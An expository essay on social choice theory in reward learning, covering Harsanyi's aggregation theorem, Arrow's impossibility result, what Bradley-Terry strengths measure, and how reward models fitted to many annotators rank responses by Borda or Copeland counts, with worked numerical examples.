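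We can sometimes work backward from the observer's ranking to the weights. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) ask when a social preference reveals a unique rate of exchange between the probabilities of two people getting their favorite options. In the joke example, an observer who is indifferent between A and C must weight the annotators equally on the original scales. But if a third annotator had the same preferences as annotator 1, we could recover only the combined weight of those two. Working backward also doesn't help a developer who does not yet know how to rank A against C.

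*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a 2023 study of compromises between agents with different goals, uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem and notes that it, too, leaves open how to choose the weights. The paper argues for bargaining solutions, which pick a compromise directly, over rescaling everyone's utilities and then adding them.

### Why the theorem does not contradict Arrow's

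Arrow's conditions apply to a rule that must handle every possible combination of preferences, whereas Harsanyi's theorem concerns one observer and a single profile, or fixed list of people's preferences. The theorem doesn't restrict how the observer's weights change when people's preferences change. Suppose a developer weights the two annotators 1 and 1, then switches to 1 and 0.1 after annotator 2 comes to like B slightly less. Both rankings are based on weighted sums, so both are consistent with the theorem. Sen objected that a derivation of utilitarianism needs weights that do not depend on the utilities they multiply.

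Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, extended the theorem to many profiles, using a strong cardinal version of IIA. The proof in Mongin's 1994 article needs only the ordinary utility version. Its result covers rules that take any list of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions and return a social ranking of lotteries. If there are at least three responses and the rule satisfies IIA, Pareto indifference and the expected-utility axioms, it must use the same weights for every list. If the rule is also anonymous, the weights must be equal.

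As a way around Arrow's theorem, this result still requires comparison between people, which enters through the observer's independence axiom. If the observer prefers lottery *x* to lottery *y*, independence requires them to prefer a coin flip between *x* and a third lottery *z* to a coin flip between *y* and *z*. The coin flip halves everyone's utility gap between *x* and *y*, and it shifts each person's utilities by an amount that depends on *z*. So the observer's ranking must stay the same when everyone's utilities shrink by a common factor and shift by separate amounts. Mongin shows that, given IIA and Pareto indifference, the observer's independence axiom is equivalent to unit comparability.

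If only each person's preferences count, the rule must also give the same ranking when we rescale only one person's utilities. Mongin proves that under this condition, together with IIA and strong Pareto, one person is a dictator. The joke example shows why, since rescaling one annotator's utilities changed the totals and therefore the winner. We can produce such a change whenever two people have positive weights, so only one person can have a positive weight.

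*An impossibility theorem with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1997) derives another impossibility from Pareto and an analogue of Maskin monotonicity. Roughly, monotonicity requires that a chosen option stay chosen if it does not fall relative to any other option in anyone's preferences. Dhillon and Mertens's later work on relative utilitarianism avoids the impossibility by weakening several of Arrow's conditions, chiefly by dropping the part of IIA that makes social preferences insensitive to changes in intensity.

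These results can easily seem to conflict, as a discussion on the forum LessWrong shows. An anonymous post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), criticized coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The post argued that using cardinal preferences does not rescue the proposal, because Schmeidler and Kalai had extended Arrow's result to them. A commenter replied that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant, and that Schmeidler and Kalai give no meaning to the scale of a person's utility function. That reply works only if the AI has a common scale, which choices between lotteries do not provide. The post also suggested avoiding the impossibility by modeling people without the continuity axiom, but the continuity in Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem is a property of the aggregation procedure, not of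 anyone's preferences.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

Even with agreed weights, a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare. Sen raised this objection, and Weymark developed it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). Expected utility is one way to represent a person's preferences between lotteries, but any increasing function of it ranks the lotteries in the same order, so the person's choices do not show which of these functions measures how well off they are.

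Annotator 1 is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A (with C otherwise). Counting C as zero, B may be 60% as good for annotator 1 as A, or it may be only 36% as good and match the gamble because annotator 1 dislikes risk. Suppose that for both annotators the true benefit of a response is the square of its utility. The benefits of A, B and C are then 1, 0.36 and 0 for annotator 1, and 0, 0.49 and 1 for annotator 2. The totals are 1, 0.85 and 1, so an observer maximizing total benefit would rank B last. Harsanyi's observer cannot rank B last, because both annotators prefer B to a coin flip between A and C. In this case, maximizing total benefit conflicts with either Pareto or expected utility at the social level.

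Harsanyi replied that the purpose of observing choices under risk is to find out how much importance people attach to different outcomes. Most decision theorists disagree. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that it is a fallacy to infer strength of preference from the utilities derived from such choices. Mongin sees a reason to use these utilities anyway, because other scales would lose information about people's attitudes to risk. But he concludes that only a normative claim could connect them to strength of preference, because logic does not and the experimental evidence is mostly unfavorable.

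Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning the assumption that welfare already has a precise scale. If "well-being" never referred to one definite quantity, there may be no fact about whether B is 60% or 36% as good as A, and adopting the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale makes a vague idea precise. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a different defense, by Broome and Mathias Risse, that appeals to measurement theory. Weymark accepts that this defense identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that it settles the normative question.

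Greaves's argument is more useful for AI feedback because it makes the choice of scale a decision that a developer can defend. But it does not help set the weights. Even if gambles are the right way to measure each person's welfare, the size of annotator 1's unit relative to annotator 2's is still arbitrary.

### Fair chances and shared beliefs

Other objections concern the theorem's premises. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists several authors who criticize the theorem on distributional grounds, beginning with the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. Diamond objected to independence at the social level. Suppose B is unavailable and the observer is indifferent between A and C. By independence, the observer must be indifferent between always giving A, always giving C, and flipping a coin between the two. But an observer who cares about fair chances could reasonably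 prefer the coin flip, because it gives each annotator a chance of getting their favorite response, while the other policies leave one of them with no chance.

One reply is to include fairness in the description of the outcomes. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because nobody considered you, so the coin flip yields different outcomes from the other two policies, and independence does not require indifference between them. This saves the axiom but is awkward for RLHF, because a reward model scores a response by its text, and the same refusal would now need a different score depending on the policy that produced it.

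The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes, a caveat that *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes when applying the result to reinforcement learning. This assumption is harmless when the only uncertainty is which response a model will sample, but it matters when people judge a response by its consequences. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage someone to start a business only because they disagree about the odds of success.

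*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that when two parties with different beliefs build a machine together, having it maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is generally not Pareto optimal. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives that each party's relative weight should instead change over time according to how well that party's beliefs predicted the machine's observations. If the parties start with equal weights and the machine observes something that one thought 80% likely and the other 20%, their weights become four to one in favor of the first. Both could accept this arrangement in advance, because each gives up influence mainly in situations it considers unlikely.

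Pareto looks like the safest premise, and it doesn't have to hold exactly. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the observer violates the Pareto conditions only within some margin, social utility stays within half that margin of a weighted sum. But Pareto covers only the people whose preferences the observer counts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) imagines asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. If every user would, such a model counts as better under Pareto, whatever the copyright holders think.

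### How alignment research uses the theorem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Harsanyi's theorem as the usual technical argument for aligning AI with people's aggregate preferences. They report that Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by imagining a decision-maker who is equally likely to be anyone. They question the whole approach, partly because people may be unable to compare some options, in which case they have no utility function to add up. They also hold that comparing people's utilities requires a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide.

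Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want reward models to recover a population's average utility, and cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify this measure of social welfare. The theorem supports a weighted sum, but an average also requires equal weights and a common unit. They get equal weights by averaging over randomly drawn users, and a common unit from their choice model, which assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise. Their utilities explain choices between fixed alternatives, whereas Harsanyi's come from preferences between lotteries.

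Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi's theorem only to justify limiting social objectives to weighted sums, and they leave the developer to supply the weights. They name Pareto indifference as the only condition linking the observer's preferences to everyone else's. But because they also exclude negative weights, they need the stronger condition that the observer follow unanimous preferences.

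## What Bradley-Terry strengths measure for one annotator

Unlike Harsanyi's utilities, the scores in a reward model come from choices between finished responses. We use the Bradley-Terry model to infer the size of a preference from how consistent those choices are. If an annotator would pick one response over another 95% of the time, the first scores far higher, but at 55% it scores only slightly higher. We first consider what these gaps measure for a single annotator, where disagreement between people is not a factor.

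### From choice rates to strengths

The model gives each response a strength *s*, and the probability that the annotator picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*s*(A) − *s*(B)])).

The odds of picking A over B are the exponential of A's strength minus B's, so each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Difference in strength | Chance of picking the stronger response | Odds |
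|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 19 to 1 |
| 4.60 | 99% | 99 to 1 |

Terminology varies. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a survey, reserves "strength" for the exponential of *s* and calls *s* itself utility.

The formula follows from a simple account of noisy judgment. Suppose an annotator's utility *u* for each response is fixed, but on each occasion she perceives that utility plus a random error, and she picks whichever response looks better at that moment. Let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of an error below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)). Write *v* for the perceived value of a response and *t* for e^(−*v*), so that the response with the higher *v* has the lower *t*. The probability that *t* exceeds any given number *k* is then exp(−*k*e^*u*),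 which is the formula for the waiting time until an alarm that goes off at random at an average rate of e^*u*. The annotator in effect picks the response whose alarm rings first. Of two such alarms, A's rings first with a probability equal to its share of the combined rate:

P(A over B) = e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*u*(A) − *u*(B)])).

In the dinner recipe example in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the random term has the same distribution but represents a diner's taste, which varies from one diner to the next. For a single annotator, the term must vary from one occasion to the next, perhaps with her mood or attention. Both accounts lead to the same formula, so we cannot tell from a choice rate alone which is true.

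### What repeated choices determine

The derivation fixed the amount of noise. In general, the utility difference has to be multiplied by a noise scale, β, which is larger for people who choose more consistently. Suppose Ana's utilities for Thai food, pizza and burgers are 9, 1 and 0, and her β is 0.25. The differences in strength are then 2 between Thai food and pizza and 0.25 between pizza and burgers, so she picks Thai food over pizza 88% of the time and pizza over burgers 56% of the time. Someone who knew only these rates could work out that the first gap is eight times the second. If β doubled, the rates would rise to 98% and 62%, and the ratio of the gaps would stay the same. But Ana would produce the same new rates if β stayed the same and all her preferences became twice as strong. Her own noise therefore sets the unit of strength, and it may differ from other people's.

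The zero point is arbitrary too, because adding the same number to every strength changes no probability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the zero point by requiring the strengths to sum to zero. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that comparisons contain no information about the average utility of the items, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do. An annotator who finds three replies excellent could produce the same choice rates as one who finds all three insulting. A rule that multiplies people's utilities together needs a meaningful zero, so it cannot use Bradley-Terry strengths.

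Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) show in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that choices determine the difference in strength between two options only if a chain of observed choices connects them. In RLHF, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects answers about recipes to answers about medicine, and each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. This doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because every policy answers every prompt and the zeros cancel. But a developer who treats a gap of 2 on one prompt as equal to a gap of 2 on another assumes that the annotator is equally noisy on both.

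Repeated choices can also show that the model is wrong. Under the model, for any three responses, the odds of A over B, times the odds of B over C, times the odds of C over A, must equal 1, because the differences in strength cancel. If Ana picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time (odds of three to one each), she must pick A over C 90% of the time (odds of nine to one). If she picks A over C only 80% of the time, no strengths fit her choices. As Alós-Ferrer and Mihm explain, the condition means that a cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, is as likely as its reverse. The test requires all three comparisons because, if Ana never compares A with C, some set of strengths will fit her other two rates perfectly, whatever they are, and that fit is no evidence for the model.

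### Luce's condition and Arrow's

Bradley-Terry is the two-option case of a rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for choices from lists of any length. The probability of picking an option is its e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over the whole list, so the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from Arrow's condition of the same name.

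Luce's condition applies when the list of options changes but preferences don't, and it can describe a single person's choices. Arrow's condition restricts how a group's ranking may respond when people's preferences change over a fixed set of options. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's labels satisfies Luce's condition by construction but, like Borda counting, violates Arrow's. The economists Pattanaik and Barrett assume Luce's axiom and a probabilistic version of Arrow's condition as separate premises. Adding unanimity and a further condition, they prove that the group always adopts one particular person's choice probabilities.

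Luce's condition is doubtful for text, because two responses can be nearly equivalent. Xu and colleagues give the example of three possible guesses at a person's favorite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are equally likely to pick "dog" or "cat" from a pair, Luce's rule can give each of the three guesses a third of the choices, although adding a synonym for "cat" should not reduce support for "dog". The problem becomes serious when annotators choose from longer lists. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the style of OpenAI's GPT-4 to that of the older GPT-3.5, and each query shows three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 answers get about 23% of the choices each and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%, so a fit based on Luce's rule scores the less popular style higher. Xu and colleagues demonstrate a reversal of this kind, but find the flaw much less pronounced with pairwise comparisons.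 When each list has only two options, Luce's condition rules out nothing, so the model has to be tested against the rule about triples.

### The sense in which strengths are cardinal

Psychologists measured sensations by the consistency of people's judgments long before anyone applied the method to AI feedback. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) traces the method to Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century and quotes its motto that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people notice them always or never. In the 1920s, L. L. Thurstone developed a model of comparative judgment much like Bradley-Terry, but with normally distributed errors.

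Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gave a theorem, stated in Ryan's *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (2015), that two conditions together guarantee a utility function in which a higher choice rate always means a larger utility difference. The first, the quadruple condition, requires that for any four options, P(A over B) is at least P(C over D) exactly when P(A over C) is at least P(B over D). The second requires a rich supply of options. If someone picks A over B at least 70% of the time and A over C at most 70% of the time, there must be an option that A beats exactly 70% of the time, and likewise for every other rate strictly between 0 and 100%. Davidson and Marschak add that any two such functions for the same person differ only in their zero and unit, so the utilities are cardinal.

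The theorem does not assume logistic noise or any other particular kind. Ana picks pizza over burgers 56% of the time. Suppose we find a dish that she picks over pizza 56% of the time, then another that she picks over that dish 56% of the time, and so on. If Thai food is eight such steps above pizza, the gap between Thai food and pizza is eight times the gap between pizza and burgers.

We can learn much less from Ana's choices without the intermediate dishes. She chooses Thai food over pizza 88% of the time, pizza over burgers 56% of the time, and Thai food over burgers 90% of the time. Debreu's principle alone lets us conclude only that the gap between Thai food and pizza is larger than the gap between pizza and burgers. If we set Thai food at 1 and burgers at 0, pizza could be anywhere between 0 and one half. The eight-to-one ratio between the two gaps comes from the logistic formula.

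These utilities also do not have to match the ones inferred from Ana's choices between gambles. Davidson and Marschak treat the match as a further hypothesis to test. If it holds, the utility of a coin flip between Thai food and burgers is exactly halfway between theirs, so she picks Thai food over the coin flip as often as she picks the coin flip over burgers. If those frequencies differ, she has two cardinal scales, and Harsanyi's theorem applies only to the one from gambles.

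### How the noise assumption sets the spacing

The link function turns a difference in strength into a probability, and it depends on how the errors are distributed. The table gives the differences that correspond to choice rates of 75% and 99% under three assumptions about that distribution. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios in the last column can be compared between rows.

| Distribution of the difference between the two errors | 75% | 99% | Ratio |
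|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 1.10 | 4.60 | 4.2 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3.4 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.0 |

All three put the responses in a pair in the same order, but they can disagree about which model is better overall. Suppose a new version of a chatbot answers one prompt better than the old version and four others worse. Ana would pick the new answer to the first prompt 99% of the time, and the old answer to each of the other four 75% of the time. With logistic noise, the gain of 4.60 is larger than the total loss of 4.39, so the new version is better. With normal noise, the gain is 2.33 and the total loss is 2.70, so the old version is better.

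Ana's choices could in principle show which assumption is right. If she picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, logistic noise implies that she picks A over C 90% of the time, and normal noise implies 91%. But detecting a difference that small would take thousands of repeated judgments of the same pair. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) warns that a link function chosen in advance may be wrong, and proposes learning the function from the data along with the strengths, assuming that the function never decreases.

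The logistic link is a good default when nothing else is known. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* notes that, given the items' average scores, the Bradley-Terry model maximizes entropy, which roughly means that it adds as little further structure as possible. The survey compares the model's role to that of the normal distribution. Maximizing entropy is not, however, evidence about the errors that annotators make.

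### Whether strength measures importance

Even with the right link function, a large difference in strength may not mean the stakes are high. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* describes two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Davidson and Marschak had noticed the same problem with money. Anyone would always take six cents over five, and $5,000 over nothing, but it is absurd to conclude that the two differences in utility are equal.

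The model goes wrong partly because its derivation assumes that each response has an independent error. Two nearly identical responses share almost everything that could sway Ana, such as her patience with long answers that day. The shared errors cancel, so her choice depends only on the spelling mistake.

Adding a third response would reveal the problem. Suppose Ana picks the correctly spelled answer over the misspelled one 99% of the time, and over a quite different answer 60% of the time. By the rule about triples, she should pick the misspelled answer over the different one only 1.5% of the time. But one spelling mistake might only lower the rate from 60% to 59%. That would imply a strength difference of about 0.04 between the correctly spelled and misspelled answers, while the direct comparison implies 4.60.

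Experiments on choices between gambles have found a similar pattern. People rarely choose an option when another is transparently at least as good in every respect and better in some, however small the advantage. Ryan describes this as a major limitation of models based on utility differences. He also cites work that casts doubt on such models even when neither option dominates the other.

A defender of Bradley-Terry can reply that consistency and importance usually go together. When Ana is torn between two quite different answers, a large improvement to one will change many more of her choices than a small improvement will. Replacing accurate health information in one answer with dangerous advice might lower how often she chooses it over the other from 60% to 5%. That is a strength difference of 3.35, about 80 times that of the spelling mistake. Strengths fitted to varied comparisons should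 therefore track importance better than the choice rate on a single pair does.

The reply works less well when annotators cannot see what matters. If two medical answers differ only in a dose, and one dose is lethal, an annotator without medical training may pick the safe answer little more than half the time. The fitted difference in strength would then be close to zero. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* offers some evidence that strengths miss part of what annotators consider important. A model trained on what annotators said they would pay for improvements predicted other such statements with 56% lower mean squared error than a model trained on choices. But a difference in units alone would also raise this error, so the result does not show how closely strength and importance are correlated.

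### Consistent annotators and pairs judged once

If Ana always picks A over B, no finite difference in strength reproduces her rate of 100%, and a larger difference always fits better. If she is equally consistent about every pair, her choices reveal only her ranking, even if some of her preferences are much stronger than others. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) describes the utility function behind choice probabilities as immaterial when all rankings are deterministic. Davidson and Marschak exclude this case by assuming that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and warn that dropping the assumption "may well not be trivial". Alós-Ferrer and Mihm allow probabilities of zero by treating an option that someone never picks from a list as if it were missing from that list, but those choices then don't show how its strength compares with the others'.

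All the information about intensity therefore comes from inconsistency in the annotator's choices. Training annotators to be more careful makes their rankings more reliable, but as their choices approach perfect consistency, the relative sizes of their preferences become harder to recover. Perfectly consistent choices provide only a ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Most developers never observe choice rates. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison between any two responses. If every response had its own free score, one label on an isolated pair would push the difference between the two scores toward infinity. Reward models usually avoid this because they compute scores from features that many responses share. In the simplest version that Xu and colleagues mention, the score is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text.

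Suppose the only feature is whether an answer cites a source, and Ana picks the answer with a source in 88 out of 100 different pairs. The fit then gives citing a source a weight of about 2. But Ana labeled each pair only once, so we don't know whether she would ever choose differently on the same pair. She may be consistent, always wanting sources for 88 of the questions and never for the other 12. The weight would then measure how often she picks the answer with a source across questions, not how much she cares about sources on any one question. The fit would be the same if the 100 labels came from 100 different people.

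## What one reward model fitted to many annotators computes

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to labels from people who disagree still gives each response one score. With enough data, and if the model is free to give each response any score, ranking responses by these scores is a form of Borda counting. It orders them by Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

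### Why the fitted scores follow Borda

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people choosing among three colors. Two rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone judges every pair, red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

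| | Share who choose the first color | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair, and it even predicts that a majority would choose red over blue, when only 40% do. But its average win rate for each color is correct. Red's actual win rates are 100% against green and 40% against blue, the predicted rates are 82% and 58%, and both pairs average 70%. The averages also match for blue, at 60%, and for green, at 20%.

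This happens because of how the fit responds to a change in one score. If a response wins more often on average than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. At the best fit neither change can help, so for every response *y*

Borda(*y*) = average over *z* of 1 / (1 + exp(−[*s*(*y*) − *s*(*z*)])),

where *z* is drawn from the pool of responses that annotators compare. (The pool includes *y* itself, which counts as a tie.) The right-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with score *s*(*y*). Every response faces the same pool, so this prediction depends only on the response's own score, and it rises as the score rises. One response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

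Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in the 1920s, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. These early authors assumed that choices follow the model, but the equation holds for any choice rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the result for RLHF and applies it to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions annotators receive. Anthropic asked some raters to prefer helpful responses and others to prefer responses that refused harmful requests, then combined the data. A reward model fitted to all of it aggregates across both instructions as well as across people.

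The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, unrestricted score for each response. Real reward models meet neither condition, so they can only approximate the Borda ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise the score of a response that always loses would keep falling without limit.

### Numerical scores that still violate independence

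If every annotator always follows a fixed ranking, the comparisons contain only ordinal information and Arrow's theorem applies to the fit. The scores give a complete and transitive ranking, and no annotator is a dictator. The idealized fit also respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers response A to response B, A beats any third response at least as often as B does. The fit must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

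In the color example, suppose the two people who like red best swap green and blue, so that they now rank the colors red, blue, green. All five people still order red and blue the same way, but blue now has 8 wins to red's 7 and moves into first place. The reward model produces real numbers in both cases, but the fit computed them from rankings alone, so they are not evidence that the theorem has been avoided.

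Inconsistent annotators also reveal something about how strong their preferences are, but the ranking of two responses still depends on the other responses in the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of annotator, each following a Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
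|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Type A picks response 1 over response 2 about 99% of the time, and type B picks response 2 nearly always. Type B's preference is stronger, but both rates are so close to 100% that response 2 wins only 50.2% of these comparisons. Against response 3, response 1 wins 57.5% of the time and response 2 only 52.0%. Response 2 therefore leads if response 3 is rare in the pool, and response 1 leads if response 3 is more common.

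Suppose responses 1 and 2 appear equally often. When response 3 makes up 2% of the pool, the Borda scores are 50.05% for response 1 and 50.14% for response 2. At 4%, they are 50.20% and 50.18%, so response 1 now ranks higher. These margins are tiny, but when all three responses appear equally often, response 1 leads by 1.7 percentage points despite its lower average reward. Shirali and colleagues stress that more data would not remove this dependence on sampling. They also find that, with equal sampling, doubling everyone's noise gives response 2 the higher score again.

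Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition concerns changes in people's preferences, as in the color example, but in Shirali and colleagues' example nobody's preferences change. The order of responses 1 and 2 depends on how often a third response appears, and developers seldom choose that frequency deliberately. The responses usually come from a language model, which may express one answer in dozens of ways and another in only a few. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding such near-duplicates can change the scores of other responses. Response 1 could therefore overtake response 2 just because the model produced many paraphrases of response 3.

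### Compromise and blandness

The Borda ranking tends to favor responses that many people find acceptable, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a preference for breadth of acceptability over depth of support. In the color example, three of the five people rank blue first, yet it loses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive and want the majority's favorite to win. A defender of Borda can answer that two people rank blue last, whereas nobody ranks red last. Red is the better choice for the group as a whole if the majority only slightly prefers blue to red and the other two strongly dislike blue, but blue is better if the majority's preference is the strong one. We can't tell from the rankings which is the case, and, as Roberts suggested, Borda counting is a reasonable guess for a utilitarian who has no other information.

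Critics of Borda counting usually say that it rewards blandness, because a response with no strong supporters can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of different lengths and three equally common types of annotator.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
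| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, because it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. In the comparison with the short summary, types A and C prefer the medium one by 1 point and pick it 73% of the time, 23 percentage points above an even split. Type B prefers the short summary by 3 points and picks it 95% of the time, 45 percentage points above an even split. Type B's preference is three times as strong but counts only about twice as much, so the two mild preferences narrowly outweigh it. More careful labeling would make this effect stronger. If the annotators were perfectly consistent, type B's preference would count no more than anyone else's, and the medium summary would win two-thirds of the time.

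Choosing the medium summary may be reasonable. It gives everyone a reward of 1, whereas each alternative gives two types nothing, so maximin would choose it too (if the types' reward levels can be compared). But the Borda score does not take into account who is worst off, and it can also favor a majority with little at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see content other than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

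Shirali and colleagues look for the same effects in a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divide the respondents by political leaning and estimate each group's rewards for the four possible answers. The third answer has the highest Borda score, although each group ranks it only second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", has the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each answer serves as the alternative also changes the Borda winner. The respondents described their own plans, not which answer a chatbot should give, so the results show that realistic divisions of opinion can produce these effects but not how often they occur in RLHF.

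### When one model can represent a mixed population

Even if every annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, their pooled choices usually do not. Under the rule about triples from the single-annotator case, the odds of response 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1 must multiply to 1. In Shirali and colleagues' first example they multiply to about 0.80, so no set of scores reproduces the pooled choice rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers a majority cycle in which each response beats the next by two to one, as in the business-plan example, and the product is 8.

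Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that one model can represent the pooled preferences if and only if each response has a positive number *h* such that the odds of *y* over *y*′ are *h*(*y*)/*h*(*y*′) for every pair that annotators compare. A response's score is then the logarithm of its *h*. One way to meet this condition is to draw the winning and losing responses for each prompt independently from two separate distributions. The score is then the log of how much more common a response is among winners than among losers. Independence fails if, for example, somebody creates each winning response by editing the losing one. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations of independence as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong for the data.

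When no exact representation exists, fitting finds the model whose predicted choice rates are closest to the real ones. The distance is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data by altering the choice rates so that the model no longer held but the closest fit stayed the same. With about 131,000 comparisons, the scores approached the same target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted choice rates was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. When the model doesn't hold, more data brings the scores nearer to the closest fit, but that fit still gets some choice rates wrong.

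A perfect fit doesn't show that annotators agree, either. In the summary-length example, scores of 0.013 for the medium summary and 0 for the other two reproduce every pooled choice rate, although the three types of annotator want different things and the medium summary has the lowest average reward. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about inattentive annotators. If they systematically favor familiar formats or concise answers, a Bradley-Terry model can represent that habit perfectly, but the scores will not match what they would prefer on reflection.

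A reward model can fit worse when it is made more detailed. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model distinguishes more features. The second comes from disagreements that no single set of scores can reproduce, and it can grow, because distinguishing more responses exposes more preference cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

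### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Halpern and colleagues note that when developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the fitted model ranks responses by Copeland's rule instead, which counts how many pairwise majority contests each response wins. This follows from the Borda result because every choice rate is then 0 or 100%, so a response's average win rate is the share of alternatives it beats.

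In the color example, blue wins both of its contests, red wins one and green wins none, so majority labels put blue first. Many people will find this an improvement, but Copeland's rule discards even more information, because it counts a 51% majority as much as a unanimous vote. The medium summary's 50.3% wins therefore count as much as any others.

Copeland's rule violates IIA too. In the business-plan cycle, each response wins one contest, so all three tie. Suppose annotator 3, who ranks the responses C, A, B, moves C to last place. A now wins two contests and B wins one, so A ranks above B, even though no annotator has changed their order of A and B.

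### Restricted reward models and unanimity

Borda counting and Copeland's rule respect unanimity when each response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when the reward model is a weighted sum of features, even if every annotator's own preferences also come from such a sum. Bradley-Terry and a broad class of other fitting methods can fail in this way.

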